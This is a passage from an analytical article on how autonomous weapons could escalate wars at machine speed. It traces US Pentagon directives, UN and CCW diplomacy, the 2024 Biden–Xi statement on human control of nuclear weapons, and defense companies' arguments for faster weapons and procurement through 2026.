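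Some ideas also changed meaning as they were cited. CNAS (2021) treated the Chinese "singularity" and the American "hyperwar" as names for much the same hypothesis, and warned that either could make people lose control over escalation and over how a war ends. Allen and Husain had instead used hyperwar to argue for moving faster. CNAS also attributed the singularity to "Chinese scholars" in general, although Kania's study had traced it to Chen alone.

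### Later evidence

By 2021 researchers could explain several ways in which automated fighting might lead to a larger war, in much more detail than Scharre had in 2016, but they had observed almost none of them. The central claim was that two countries' autonomous weapons could set each other off and start a war, and as of late 2026 there was still no publicly known case of this.

Leys's claim about unmanned losses has better support. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not use force. These cases show that governments can tolerate losing a machine. But both drones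 had remote pilots, so the cases are not evidence of how a government would react if a machine had fired first.

A later game suggests that an AI adviser could also make war more likely by being too mild, rather than too aggressive. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI-run and a human-run version of the US National Security Council in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The AI council tried to minimize confrontation, which encouraged the team playing China to move more aggressively against it. The human council also decided not to defend two small Taiwanese-held island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent ships to run China's blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. Americans played the Chinese side, so real Chinese leaders might have read the AI's restraint differently. Still, the result fits RAND's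 view that machines handle signals poorly.

Practical work has followed RAND's advice to consider escalation before the weapons enter service. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, had run a wargame on unmanned ships and aircraft and worked out options for new rules at sea and in the air. Some existing agreements between the United States and China cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. Others require precautions that an uncrewed ship cannot take, such as posting a lookout around the clock.

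## Machine-speed escalation in official defense and diplomatic documents

Research on flash war has had a limited effect on official documents. Governments have written mostly about autonomous weapons hitting the wrong target or killing civilians. When they mention escalation, they rarely name speed as the cause, and they have made no binding agreement to slow their weapons down.

### The Pentagon's 2012 directive

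The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. The directive does not use the word "escalation," although Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted it, later wrote about flash war. CNAS noted his role in the drafting when it published Scharre (2023), a commentary on the later revision. Scharre moved from the Pentagon to CNAS, a think tank, after the original directive and wrote about flash war in 2016. He is the best-documented link between official policy and the flash war literature.

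Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, observed that the directive made the United States the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons. He also noted that it appeared as news was spreading of *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban. The report had come out only two days before the directive, so it can hardly have shaped a policy that a working group had already drafted.

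The drafters wanted to prevent failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. Their list of causes includes software errors, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. In a flash war, however, most weapons might hit targets they were authorized to attack. Suppose two countries allow their drones to return fire, and one drone shoots first because of a software error. Only that first shot clearly counts as an unintended engagement, because every later shot is authorized return fire against a drone that was shooting.

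Speed comes up in two of the directive's rules. The first requires a weapon to finish its attack within a timeframe that fits its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator before continuing. If a commander sends a drone to hunt radars for 30 minutes and it finds none, it cannot keep looking without an operator's approval. This limits what Scharre later called damage potential, but it does much less to limit escalation, because two swarms can exchange a great deal of fire in 30 minutes.

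Under the second rule, speed is a reason for lighter review. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. But supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" need only go through the ordinary approval process, provided they do not select people as targets.

The directive also requires engineers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in tests, including behavior that arises from a complex environment. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing the interactions that Scharre and Velez-Green later worried about. However, the Pentagon cannot run such tests on a rival's weapons.

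Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much the senior review has restrained. By 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Some officers also thought the policy was stricter than it was. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel working on counter-drone defenses who said in 2021 that a person had to authorize each engagement. The directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might do by choosing when to switch a weapon on.

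### Why diplomats talked about humanitarian law

Panelists at the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, said that international discussion began in the UN Human Rights Council and has continued under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013. In both forums, the discussion turned toward the victims of war. The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so it is part of international humanitarian law, the law on how armed forces may fight.

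Humanitarian law barely addresses escalation. It applies once there is an armed conflict and, by design, binds both sides equally, regardless of who was right to start. The UN Charter governs the decision to use force, and states usually handle the risk of accidental war through arms control or hotlines. A diplomat in Geneva who wants to discuss a crisis between two nuclear powers is therefore going beyond what the treaty was written for.

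The law also suits the way armed forces examine weapons. A government's lawyers can review one missile's test results and intended use and judge whether it can attack lawfully, without information from another country. The danger of escalation comes from how two countries' weapons react to each other, so a rule would have to make rivals reveal how their weapons respond to an attack, or keep those weapons apart. Few governments would tell an enemy how their weapons respond, since the enemy could use that information to trick them.

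The advocates involved also shaped the debate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a recognized role in promoting humanitarian law, and it stays neutral about the causes of wars so that both sides will let it help prisoners and the wounded. The campaign for a ban grew partly out of human rights groups, and a machine that kills a person is much easier to explain to the public than a feedback loop between two air defenses. Opponents of a ban could accept humanitarian law as the basis for discussion because they were already bound by it and could argue that it was enough.

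In November 2019, the CCW's members adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for their use, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. They also listed hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation as risks to consider. Neither speed nor escalation appears among the principles.

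A few states did raise escalation in their working papers. Pakistan has been among the most persistent, arguing that autonomous weapons could make a crisis between rivals unstable and that humanitarian law alone cannot deal with this. It has an obvious interest, because its main rival, India, is richer and can afford more of the weapons. In a paper for the CCW's review conference in December 2021, China urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts. It presumably had the United States in mind. The danger in the paper comes from one country's pursuit of superiority, which could take years, so the argument would hold even if the weapons were slow.

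The United States, Britain and five other countries proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023. According to their title, the articles were based on humanitarian law. Such articles could outlaw a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus, but they would not prevent two lawful weapons from starting a fight.

### The commission that named the problem

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president, gave the clearest official American account of machine-speed escalation in its final report, in March 2021. It warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could lead to unintended escalation and unstable crises. The commission said this could happen if the weapons failed, if they interacted in complex and untested ways, or if machines or people misread an opponent's actions. AI would also speed up warfare, leaving less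 time to de-escalate.

This is almost the whole flash war argument, including the feedback between opposing systems that the 2012 directive leaves out. The commission recommended that the United States state publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also wanted talks with both countries about crises, and suggested automatic tripwires that would keep systems from escalating in certain situations without a person's approval. These would resemble a stock market's circuit breakers, but each side would have to trust that the other had installed them and left them on.

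The same report also argues for going faster. The commissioners wrote that people would be unable to defend against AI-enabled missiles, drone swarms and cyberattacks without AI of their own, and they urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI-enabled war by 2025. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would keep to one. These positions are compatible if the fast systems stay defensive and the governments talk to each other, but it was much easier to get money for AI from Congress than to get Beijing to agree to a tripwire.

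One documented line of influence runs through the commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, who had asked in 2016 how the United States would respond to faster "Terminators" and had run CNAS before he became deputy secretary of defense. The commission's case for defensive AI also resembles Allen and Husain's, but this is weak evidence of influence because Lynn had made nearly the same argument about computer networks in 2010.

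The commission could only recommend. It closed later in 2021, and its warning about interactions between weapons did not become a rule.

### The revised directive of 2023

The Pentagon could have added such a rule when it rewrote Directive 3000.09. By then Michael Horowitz, who had written "When Speed Kills", ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which handles requests for senior review. But the new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023, also doesn't mention escalation.

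His presence therefore shows that the Pentagon knew of the research, but not that the research changed the policy. The directive may lack a rule about crises because it covers buying and testing weapons. Officials could instead deal with escalation in war plans and rules of engagement, which are mostly secret.

Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The additions include the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to help with that review. Several smaller changes affect how a fast weapon might be used.

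| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | It must fit the time the commander intended | It must also fit the intended area and other constraints |
| Supervised defenses exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks | Also those protecting remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with no mention of time-critical attacks |
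| Location of the exempt weapon | At the base or aboard the vehicle | It may be elsewhere and connected by a network |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no stated exception |
| Reducing the risk of failure | Minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements | Reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" |
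| Cyber operations | Not covered | Not covered |

The new limit on area is an improvement. A drone allowed to search for targets only inside a 20-by-20-kilometer box cannot cross a border to find them, however long it stays in the air. The change to the waiver probably matters less than it appears to, because another part of the directive still requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

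The wider exemption is more worrying. It now lets the Pentagon put an automatic gun on an unmanned ship, with a supervisor hundreds of kilometers away, without the senior review. That supervisor needs a working radio link to switch the gun off, whereas a nearby crew could do it by hand. The exemption makes humanitarian sense because a gun on an empty ship that shoots at drones is unlikely to kill anyone. But two such ships from rival navies could start shooting at each other, and many flash war scenarios begin in roughly this way.

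Human Rights Watch judged that the new directive revised the old one without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. That seems right, at least for escalation.

### Summits, a declaration and resolutions

From 2023 diplomats also discussed military AI outside the CCW, where they could consider more than humanitarian law. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the first one, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December. Most of the resulting documents mention escalation, usually in a list of dangers.

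| Document | Dangers related to escalation | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Unintended escalation in the use of force | To keep talking and develop national policies |
| US Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | None named; it deals with bias, accidents and failures | To take ten voluntary measures, including tests, training and ways to switch systems off |
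| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | An arms race and a lower threshold for conflict | To send their views to the Secretary-General |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | An arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict | To follow voluntary principles |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Much the same list as in the Blueprint | To send their views to the Secretary-General |

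The diplomats at The Hague warned that an armed force that adopts AI too early, without enough testing, could cause accidental harm, and that one that adopts it too late could be at a disadvantage. Both warnings are true, but a general could not use them to decide whether to wait.

The American declaration's measure on switching systems off closely follows the wording of the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable", which the 2023 directive also quotes. The similar wording is good evidence of influence because the same government wrote all three documents. The other documents' lists of dangers use phrases such as "arms race" and "miscalculation", which have been common in arms control since the Cold War, so they do not show that anyone had read Scharre.

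The "lower threshold" is also a different mechanism from flash war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric explained in October 2023, in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, that because autonomous weapons seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians, governments may be quicker to enter conflicts, "inadvertently escalating violence". In this account a leader misjudges the risk and chooses to fight, whereas a flash war requires no such decision. A leader could make this mistake with slow weapons too, and faster communication between the two sides would not necessarily prevent it.

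The threshold argument has the better evidence of the two, because armed forces have already sent drones on missions they might not have given to pilots. But Leys's point that such crises may also be less dangerous is a fair reply, and the UN documents don't include it.

UN votes show wide support for some action on autonomous weapons. ICRC (2024) reported that 164 states backed the 2023 resolution, which Austria had introduced with 43 co-sponsors. The United States voted for it, while Russia and India voted against. Supporting it committed states to little, because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding and this one mainly requested a report. In 2025 the United States voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons.

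In May 2023, after nearly ten years of discussion, the CCW's experts agreed on non-binding prohibitions and limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) called these a possible basis for new rules but not specific enough.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China did agree on the narrow point that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and said both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

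Some of this language can be traced to earlier documents. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, included the same promise, but American officials removed it before publishing the final version that November. It reappeared almost word for word in the 2024 REAIM Blueprint, which China did not endorse. "Prudent and responsible" looks like a Chinese contribution, because the same words are in China's 2021 paper for the CCW. The promise of human control also matches a 2021 recommendation by the American AI commission, although no public document shows that Biden's negotiators were following it.

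The Lima statement is shorter and weaker than the 2022 promise. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform it, so it leaves out software that advises leaders and early-warning systems like the one that misled Petrov's colleagues in 1983. In the story by Price, Walker and Wiley, American and Chinese leaders approve every attack, so both governments would have kept to the Lima statement up to the nuclear exchange.

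There is no treaty, and neither government has to prove anything to the other. The statement still has some value, because a government that had secretly automated its nuclear launches would now have to lie about it, and a Chinese or American officer who opposes automating them can point to what the president said. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. In December 2024 Congress wrote a similar idea into American law as a statement of policy, under which AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

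### Speed as a goal in 2026

On January 9, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy with a different tone. "Speed wins," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it. He said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their users intend. He did not estimate either risk or explain how he had compared them.

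The memo uses the word "escalate" only for administrative matters. Officials are to escalate disputes over data to the deputy secretary, and a new board can escalate "blockers" to get them resolved quickly.

Hegseth's memo was mostly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and much less about how fast weapons fire. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports that rank projects partly by speed. One project is supposed to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years". Slow adoption is a problem for the Pentagon, where a program can take many years, and faster software updates would also help engineers fix dangerous faults. But the memo covers more than office software, which makes it much more worrying.

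But it also covers fighting. The Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. Project Grant is meant to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not explain this phrase, but it may mean that software will suggest ways to pressure a rival and then measure the response. If so, the software will have to tell a frightened opponent from one preparing to attack, and RAND's 2020 wargame gave reasons to doubt that machines are good at this.

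Fast adoption can also lead to fast fighting by reducing testing. Under the 2023 Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change beyond what the old approval covers. If a weapon depended on a commercial model, officials would have to consider whether it needed a new review each time the model was replaced. The strategy tells officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification and policy, and it sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth did not mention the directive, but most of its rules are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them.

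The under secretary for research and engineering must set up this board. Under the 2023 directive, the same official is one of three who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Emil Michael, who holds the post, summarized the new priority when the strategy came out: "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. His department measures how quickly he removes obstacles, but nobody publishes how often he rejects a weapon. An official with both jobs could still judge each weapon carefully.

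Hegseth's best defense would be that a slow United States might tempt a rival to start a war, and that such a war could be deadlier than an accident. This is Allen and Husain's old argument in a more official form. No public document shows that the strategy's drafters took it from them, and by 2026 so many officials and companies were making it that the drafters could have picked it up elsewhere. The argument supports having good AI before a rival does, but it doesn't show that the last few months gained by testing less are worth the risk.

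Congress has pushed for both more use of AI and more supervision of it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's INSS, describes provisions in the House and Senate committees' versions of the 2026 defense bill that directed the Defense Department to use commercial AI, set up ways to govern it, and create teams to assess the models.

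The reorganization continued on September 30, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent reported on December 2 (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be easier for a single command than for 20 separate units to write common rules for how American drones behave near a rival's. The command could also become a powerful advocate for using more drones.

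### Geneva at the end of 2026

Diplomacy slowed in the same year. At the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

On August 25 Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal for a treaty. In the text the ICRC published, they wrote that weapons technology has advanced "at record speed" and that autonomous weapons are "a further escalation" because they reduce human control over force. Neither phrase refers to a war that moves too fast for commanders to control. Their main fear was that machines would soon select people as targets. They also mentioned weapons that make it easier to wage war but, unlike in 2023, did not explain how this could escalate violence.

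In 2023 the UN and the ICRC had wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, but in 2026 they were asking states to begin. The Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the two organizations had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle. That month, however, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described the weapons as "already a reality" and attributed their spread to an arms race. In January, Hegseth had also cited an "AI arms race" as a reason to buy equipment with replaceable parts.

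JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC wanted to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The ban on targeting people would do little to prevent a flash war, which would probably begin between ships, drones or radars. The ban on unpredictable weapons might help, depending on how states interpret it. An air-defense battery that is predictable against a simple missile can be unpredictable against another country's swarm, but it would still be legal if lawyers tested only the missile case.

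The ICRC's proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons would be more useful. They would restrict where and for how long the weapons operate, what they attack and how much force they use, and would ensure that people can intervene in time. The limits are meant to protect civilians, but would also keep a fight between machines smaller. For example, if a weapon could fire at most four times before an operator renewed its permission, a runaway exchange would stop after four shots from each weapon. The ICRC has not proposed that rule, and armed forces would resist it for missile defense, where a fifth missile may arrive seconds after the fourth.

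The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on November 16. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to stop the spread of "these merciless weapons" and again stressed the protection of civilians, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that members start negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them.

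The conference ended on November 21 without agreeing to that. The members asked their group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. The argument was thus about whether humanitarian law is sufficient, and states could argue either side without discussing a flash war.

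Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss have a point, because the experts now have an instrument to write and a deadline. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block the result in 2028. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

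Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. Even without the great powers, such a treaty can make a weapon less acceptable and reduce the number of countries that buy it. It would do much less against a flash war between the United States and China, since neither would have to change how its weapons react to the other's. That would require an agreement between the two governments, and the Lima statement is the closest they have come.

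## Defense technology companies and the argument for speed since 2022

Since 2022, much of the public argument for speed has come from companies that sell military software and drones. Husain made the same argument in 2017, when he led SparkCognition, but the newer advocates run much bigger businesses. Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones, sensors and a program called Lattice that connects them. Palantir, founded in 2003, sells software that armed forces use to analyze data and select targets.

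Defense technology executives usually argue both that armed forces must decide faster in combat and that governments must buy and field weapons faster. These claims are separate, since an army could buy 1,000 drones in six months and have a person fly each one, or spend 20 years developing a gun that fires by itself within a second.

### Brose and the kill chain

Christian Brose combined the two claims in *The Kill Chain* (2020), which came out while he was Anduril's chief strategy officer. He had previously run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. American University's *Book Review* summarizes his "kill chain" as three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. This is close to Boyd's OODA loop. Brose thought the American kill chain had become too slow.

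The book opens with a warning that the United States had spent a decade losing war games against China, and a review for *PRISM*, *The Kill Chain* (Hammes, 2021), begins with the same warning. But a side can lose a war game because its bases are exposed or its missiles run out, so the defeats do not show that slow decisions were the cause.

Brose gave better evidence in May 2020, when he discussed the book with Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (Clark, 2020, *Transcript*). He said tens of thousands of people in the US armed forces spent their time processing data from sensors, and that "unmanned" aircraft needed many people to run them. He wanted one person to command many machines. In 2023 he told Defense One that there were "way too many people inside of way too many loops" for the United States to compete with a country that has four times its population.

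Putting one person in command of many drones reduces the number of people needed, but it leaves less time for each decision. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Congress that a manually piloted drone needs a crew of about a dozen, so 100 of them would need 1,200 people. If one person commands all 100, and each drone needs a decision every ten minutes, that person has six seconds for each decision.

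Brose also proposed that the Pentagon set aside money every year, hold contests to see which products did most to shorten the kill chain, and buy the winners in large numbers. He wanted better decisions as well as faster ones, but speed is much easier to measure. Unless the contests also penalized attacks on the wrong target, they would reward a company for leaving out a check on the target.

### Anduril's case for faster buying

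Anduril's 2022 manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", is almost entirely about procurement. Its five recommendations, listed in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), cover software, competitions, data rights, contract delays and the use of existing programs. Trae Stephens, the company's executive chairman, published a short version in War on the Rocks, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022). Its section "Outpacing the Threat" is about the speed of developing military capabilities, rather than the speed of combat that concerns writers on hyperwar. Stephens wrote that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took under seven.

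Mike Griffin, a Pentagon official, gave those figures in 2018. The American figure depends heavily on the starting point used, and is about twice the 91 months in Lewis's CNA study. Even so, few people in the Pentagon would dispute that it buys slowly.

Anduril could also point to its own record. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, Schimpf said the company's first border-surveillance system took about three months to prototype and two and a half years to reach full scale. That is impressive, although a surveillance tower is easier to get right than a weapon.

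The sequel, Anduril's *Rebuild the Arsenal* (2024), has the strongest evidence, which concerns the quantity of weapons. War games suggested that the United States would use up its critical munitions in less than a week of war with China. Yet the Pentagon's 2024 budget request included only 118 long-range antiship missiles and 34 Tomahawks. One type of cruise missile cost $1.35 million and was made at a rate of 525 a year, while a single Tesla factory made 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week. Brose made the same argument to a House committee that December, in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024).

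Palantir's Shyam Sankar gave similar figures in an interview with Jenkins of The Wall Street Journal, including $2 million for an interceptor that shoots down a $2,000 drone. In his Senate testimony, *Opening Statement*, Sankar (2025) blamed the mergers of the 1990s for separating military work from commercial innovation.

These are good reasons to build more weapons and build them faster, but they apply to a long war. Anduril warned that the United States was "utterly unprepared for day 30, let alone day 300", whereas the destroyer in Allen and Husain's scenario was lost within minutes. A country that expects to run out of missiles on the eighth day needs more of them, and making decisions faster could use them up sooner.

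### Palantir and deterrence

Palantir's executives write less about factories and more about national will. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay published in July 2023, the company's chief executive, Karp (2023), compared AI with the atomic bomb. He accepted that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks" and wanted guardrails on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. But he thought a halt would be a mistake, because adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" and American hesitation "will be punished".

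Karp and Zamiska turned the essay into a book, *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley owes its success to the American state but wastes its talent on apps, and that the Pentagon must learn to build and buy the drone swarms and robots that "will dominate the coming battlefield". In an excerpt for The Free Press, they noted that the Pentagon had requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of its budget, though that share alone doesn't show how much it should have requested.

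Karp and Zamiska mostly assert that rivals will keep developing AI weapons, though the claim is plausible because China has said it wants an intelligentized military. But they treat building such weapons and letting them make decisions as nearly the same choice, while China's own officers have argued at length about letting weapons decide.

In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points in a social media post that drew 32 million views. The post stated that the atomic age was ending and that AI would be the basis of the next era of deterrence, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But targeting software is harder to use as a deterrent than nuclear weapons are. A nuclear test shows everyone what the weapon can do, whereas a government cannot show a rival how well its software works without helping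 the rival to defeat it, and a rival who underestimates the software will not be deterred. Nuclear weapons also still exist, so an AI-enabled war between great powers could become a nuclear one.

### Schmidt's project

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the congressional AI commission that described machine-speed escalation in 2021. That year he set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that carried on much of the commission's work. SCSP's *Defense Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, among its advisers. Schmidt has also started a company that develops military drones.

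SCSP proposed Offset-X, a successor to Work's Third Offset, and revised it in *Offset X Evolved* (2025). It aimed to restore American military superiority through means such as dispersed, networked forces and human-machine teams. George Washington University reported that James Ryseff, one of the lead writers, said at the launch that AI could present commanders with options more quickly than any human staff. His claim was about the targeting cycle of a campaign, where people would still choose among the options.

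SCSP's earlier *Report on Leveraging Human Machine Teaming* (2024), produced with the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says Britain and the United States should try to deter attacks by showing that human-machine teams could reduce the military, economic and political burden of war for themselves and increase it for their enemies. A lighter burden makes a promise to defend an ally more believable, but it could also make governments more willing to go to war, as Guterres and Spoljaric warned in 2023.

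### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, which gave the industry much of what it had asked for. The initiative was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

Three weeks after the announcement, Brian Schimpf told a House subcommittee that Anduril was building systems it could produce at scale in the same 18 to 24 months (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023). He asked for frequent contests between working products, each ending in a large contract.

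The Pentagon had received only hundreds of systems by the deadline, short of its target of "multiple thousands". It kept many details secret, so outsiders could not check how many of the systems were ready for combat. It handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

The companies can say Replicator's result proves that the Pentagon buys slowly even when a senior official is pushing, while their critics can say that the industry promised speed and could not supply enough weapons that worked. Hundreds of new drones in two years is still fast for the Pentagon. However, Replicator tested only the claim about buying, so it did not show whether faster decisions win battles.

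In November 2024 the Pentagon chose Anduril's Lattice to coordinate thousands of Replicator's machines, including where an enemy has jammed communications and satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). If the machines can keep working together without a link to their operators, the operators may also be unable to stop them. Hicks had said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force", but that responsibility does not guarantee that the person can recall the machines.

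### What happened to the warning about escalation

Neither Stephens's essay nor Schimpf's testimony mentions the flash war warning of 2015 and 2016. Both men assume that better weapons deter war, and Stephens wrote that "only superior military technology can credibly deter war". The omission is understandable because they were mainly discussing contracts, but the warning was relevant because they wanted to sell thousands of autonomous weapons.

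Some of the changes they proposed could make accidents more likely. Stephens praised software companies for releasing early versions quickly, "seeing where it fails", and then improving them. This method is more dangerous for a weapon than for a photo app, because the weapon's first failure may be an attack on an airliner. Anduril complained in its 2024 document of "slow, onerous verification, certification, and testing burdens". Some of those tests are probably wasteful, but the document's main measure of success was how many weapons a factory could produce.

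Brose gave a partial answer in 2020, when he said that autonomous systems need no new theory of control because commanders have always delegated tasks to subordinates. They set limits, train and test their subordinates, and come to trust them. He used "autonomy" to describe the relationship between a person and whatever receives the task. This is a sensible way to think about one's own machines, but, like the controls Lewis described, it does not apply to a rival's.

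He also hoped that faster forces would give an enemy so many problems that it "fractures their ability to make decisions". An enemy in that state would also be unable to decide to stop fighting. Clark said players in his war games liked to overwhelm an enemy with cheap drones while a few better ones struck its command posts and long-range sensors. Such strikes against a nuclear power could set off the kind of nuclear escalation that Laird described.

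Karp reworked the warning in his essay, where the main danger is that America will hesitate while its rivals arm, rather than that two countries' machines will provoke each other. He relied on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Karp does not mention that Schelling also worried about speed. Later in the same book, Schelling discusses how weapons can make war more likely when each side gains by acting first. He thought this premium on haste was the greatest source of danger that peace would turn into all-out war.

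### The companies' best case

The companies' best argument is that a slow defender invites attack. Schimpf told Congress that the United States relied too much on small numbers of expensive weapons, and that a rival might be tempted to attack them before American industry could respond. If a country has 20 large warships and its rival has 100 missiles, the rival can fire five at each ship and perhaps win on the first day. If the country also has 2,000 drones scattered over many sites, the missiles can destroy at most 100 of them.

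This contributes to strategic stability, as hidden nuclear missiles do. But it is an argument for having many weapons, and it weakens the case for fast decisions, because an owner whose 1,900 drones will still be there tomorrow can wait an hour to find out who fired.

The case for new weapons also depends on how they change the chances of deliberate and accidental war. Suppose a rival has a 3 percent chance of attacking in a given year, and new weapons cut this to 1 percent but add a 1 percent chance of accidental war. The total chance of war falls from about 3 percent to 2, so buying the weapons makes sense. If the weapons cut the chance of attack only to 2.5 percent, the total rises to 3.5. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the companies' texts contain no estimate of the chance of accidental war.

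The companies also say that people remain accountable. Karp wanted software that keeps the machine "subordinate to its creator", and Anduril's executives told Defense One that a person would still oversee each mission. The claim has some substance, since a commander who sends a drone to the wrong place can lose her job or go to prison. It is less convincing when the same companies promise to reduce the number of people who oversee missions.

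### Interests and evidence

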